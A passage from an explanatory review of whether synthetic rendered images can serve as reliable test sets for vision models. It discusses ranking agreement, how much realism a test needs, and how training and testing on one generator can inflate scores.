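Synthetic images can rank models in the same order as real images even when the models' errors differ between the two. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) tested four models for detecting road debris on both kinds of image. The ranking was the same, but every model scored lower and produced more false detections on the synthetic images. When the researchers repeatedly drew 76 of the 200 synthetic images, to match the size of the real set, the best model never changed, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 71% of the draws.

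*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tests a simpler substitute, in which software degrades ordinary photographs instead of rendering new scenes. Accuracy on these images had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.86 with accuracy on real photographs taken in bad conditions, depending on the measure.

### Why tests may need more realism

A training set only has to teach the model something useful. Flying chairs can teach a network to match points, but its error on flying chairs doesn't predict how well it will do on a street. A test set meant to estimate real error needs conditions about as difficult as their real counterparts, in realistic proportions.

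The day and night example from the start shows why proportions matter. Equal numbers of day and night images would have covered both conditions in training, but in the test they more than doubled the apparent error because night was much rarer in reality. Weighting can correct the proportions, but it doesn't help if the rendered nights are harder or easier than real ones.

How much realism a test needs depends on its purpose. A test that ranks models only needs rendering that affects them all about equally. The rendering can be cruder still when the aim is to find possible failures, provided that someone then checks those failures on real camera images. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which simulation reproduced many of the trends seen in real tests of object detectors, but they stress that the conclusions depend on how faithful and representative the simulation is.

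Ghazanfari and colleagues defend their plain scenes as a kind of "unit test", but they go too far in arguing that a model that fails on clear, simulated objects will inevitably fail on messy real footage. Real footage also contains familiar objects whose sizes and usual movements help a model judge distance and speed, and a few coloured blocks don't provide those cues.

### Training and testing on one generator

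Comparing models on a generated test is unfair if one of them trained on images from the same generator. That model may have learned the generator's few chair designs, its way of shading metal or its rules for placing furniture. Because these recur in the test, learning them raises the model's score, but it doesn't help on photographs. The network trained on Synscapes, for example, did very well on the trains in that dataset but failed on real trains.

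Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 700 of their questions and tested it on 201 others. Its accuracy rose from 21.9% to 33.3% when it trained on the answers alone, and to 41.8% when it also trained on explanations of what had changed. That is slightly above GPT-6 Astra Pro's 39.7% on the full set, but it does not show that the small model is better at spatial reasoning. The test rooms were new to it, but they came from the same seven sources as the training rooms and had the same six kinds of change. When the researchers showed the four views in four different orders, the model answered only 11.9% of the questions correctly in all four. They did not test it on photographs, so it is unknown how much of the gain would carry over to them.

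Training and testing on images from the same graphics engine doesn't always inflate scores. *PUG* fine-tuned CLIP on about 250,000 renders with captions describing positions and textures. The average score on ARO, an existing test of image-text models, rose from 57.3% to 65.4%. Scores barely changed on the *PUG* test with left and right, which uses the same engine but different objects, going from 49.8% to 50.8% for one animal and from 54.4% to 54.2% for two. The generated test was more trustworthy here, because many ARO questions, such as the choice between "the horse eating the grass" and "the grass eating the horse", can be answered without the picture.

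Keeping training objects out of the test is therefore a useful precaution, and testing on images from a different generator or on photographs is a stronger one. Training and test sets can easily overlap. Lin's companion training set for StateSight, for example, has 3,600 pictures of intermediate steps, but they illustrate the same 900 questions as the test. Anyone who trains on them will need to generate new questions for testing. The program can do this easily, but the new diagrams will have the same style as the old ones.
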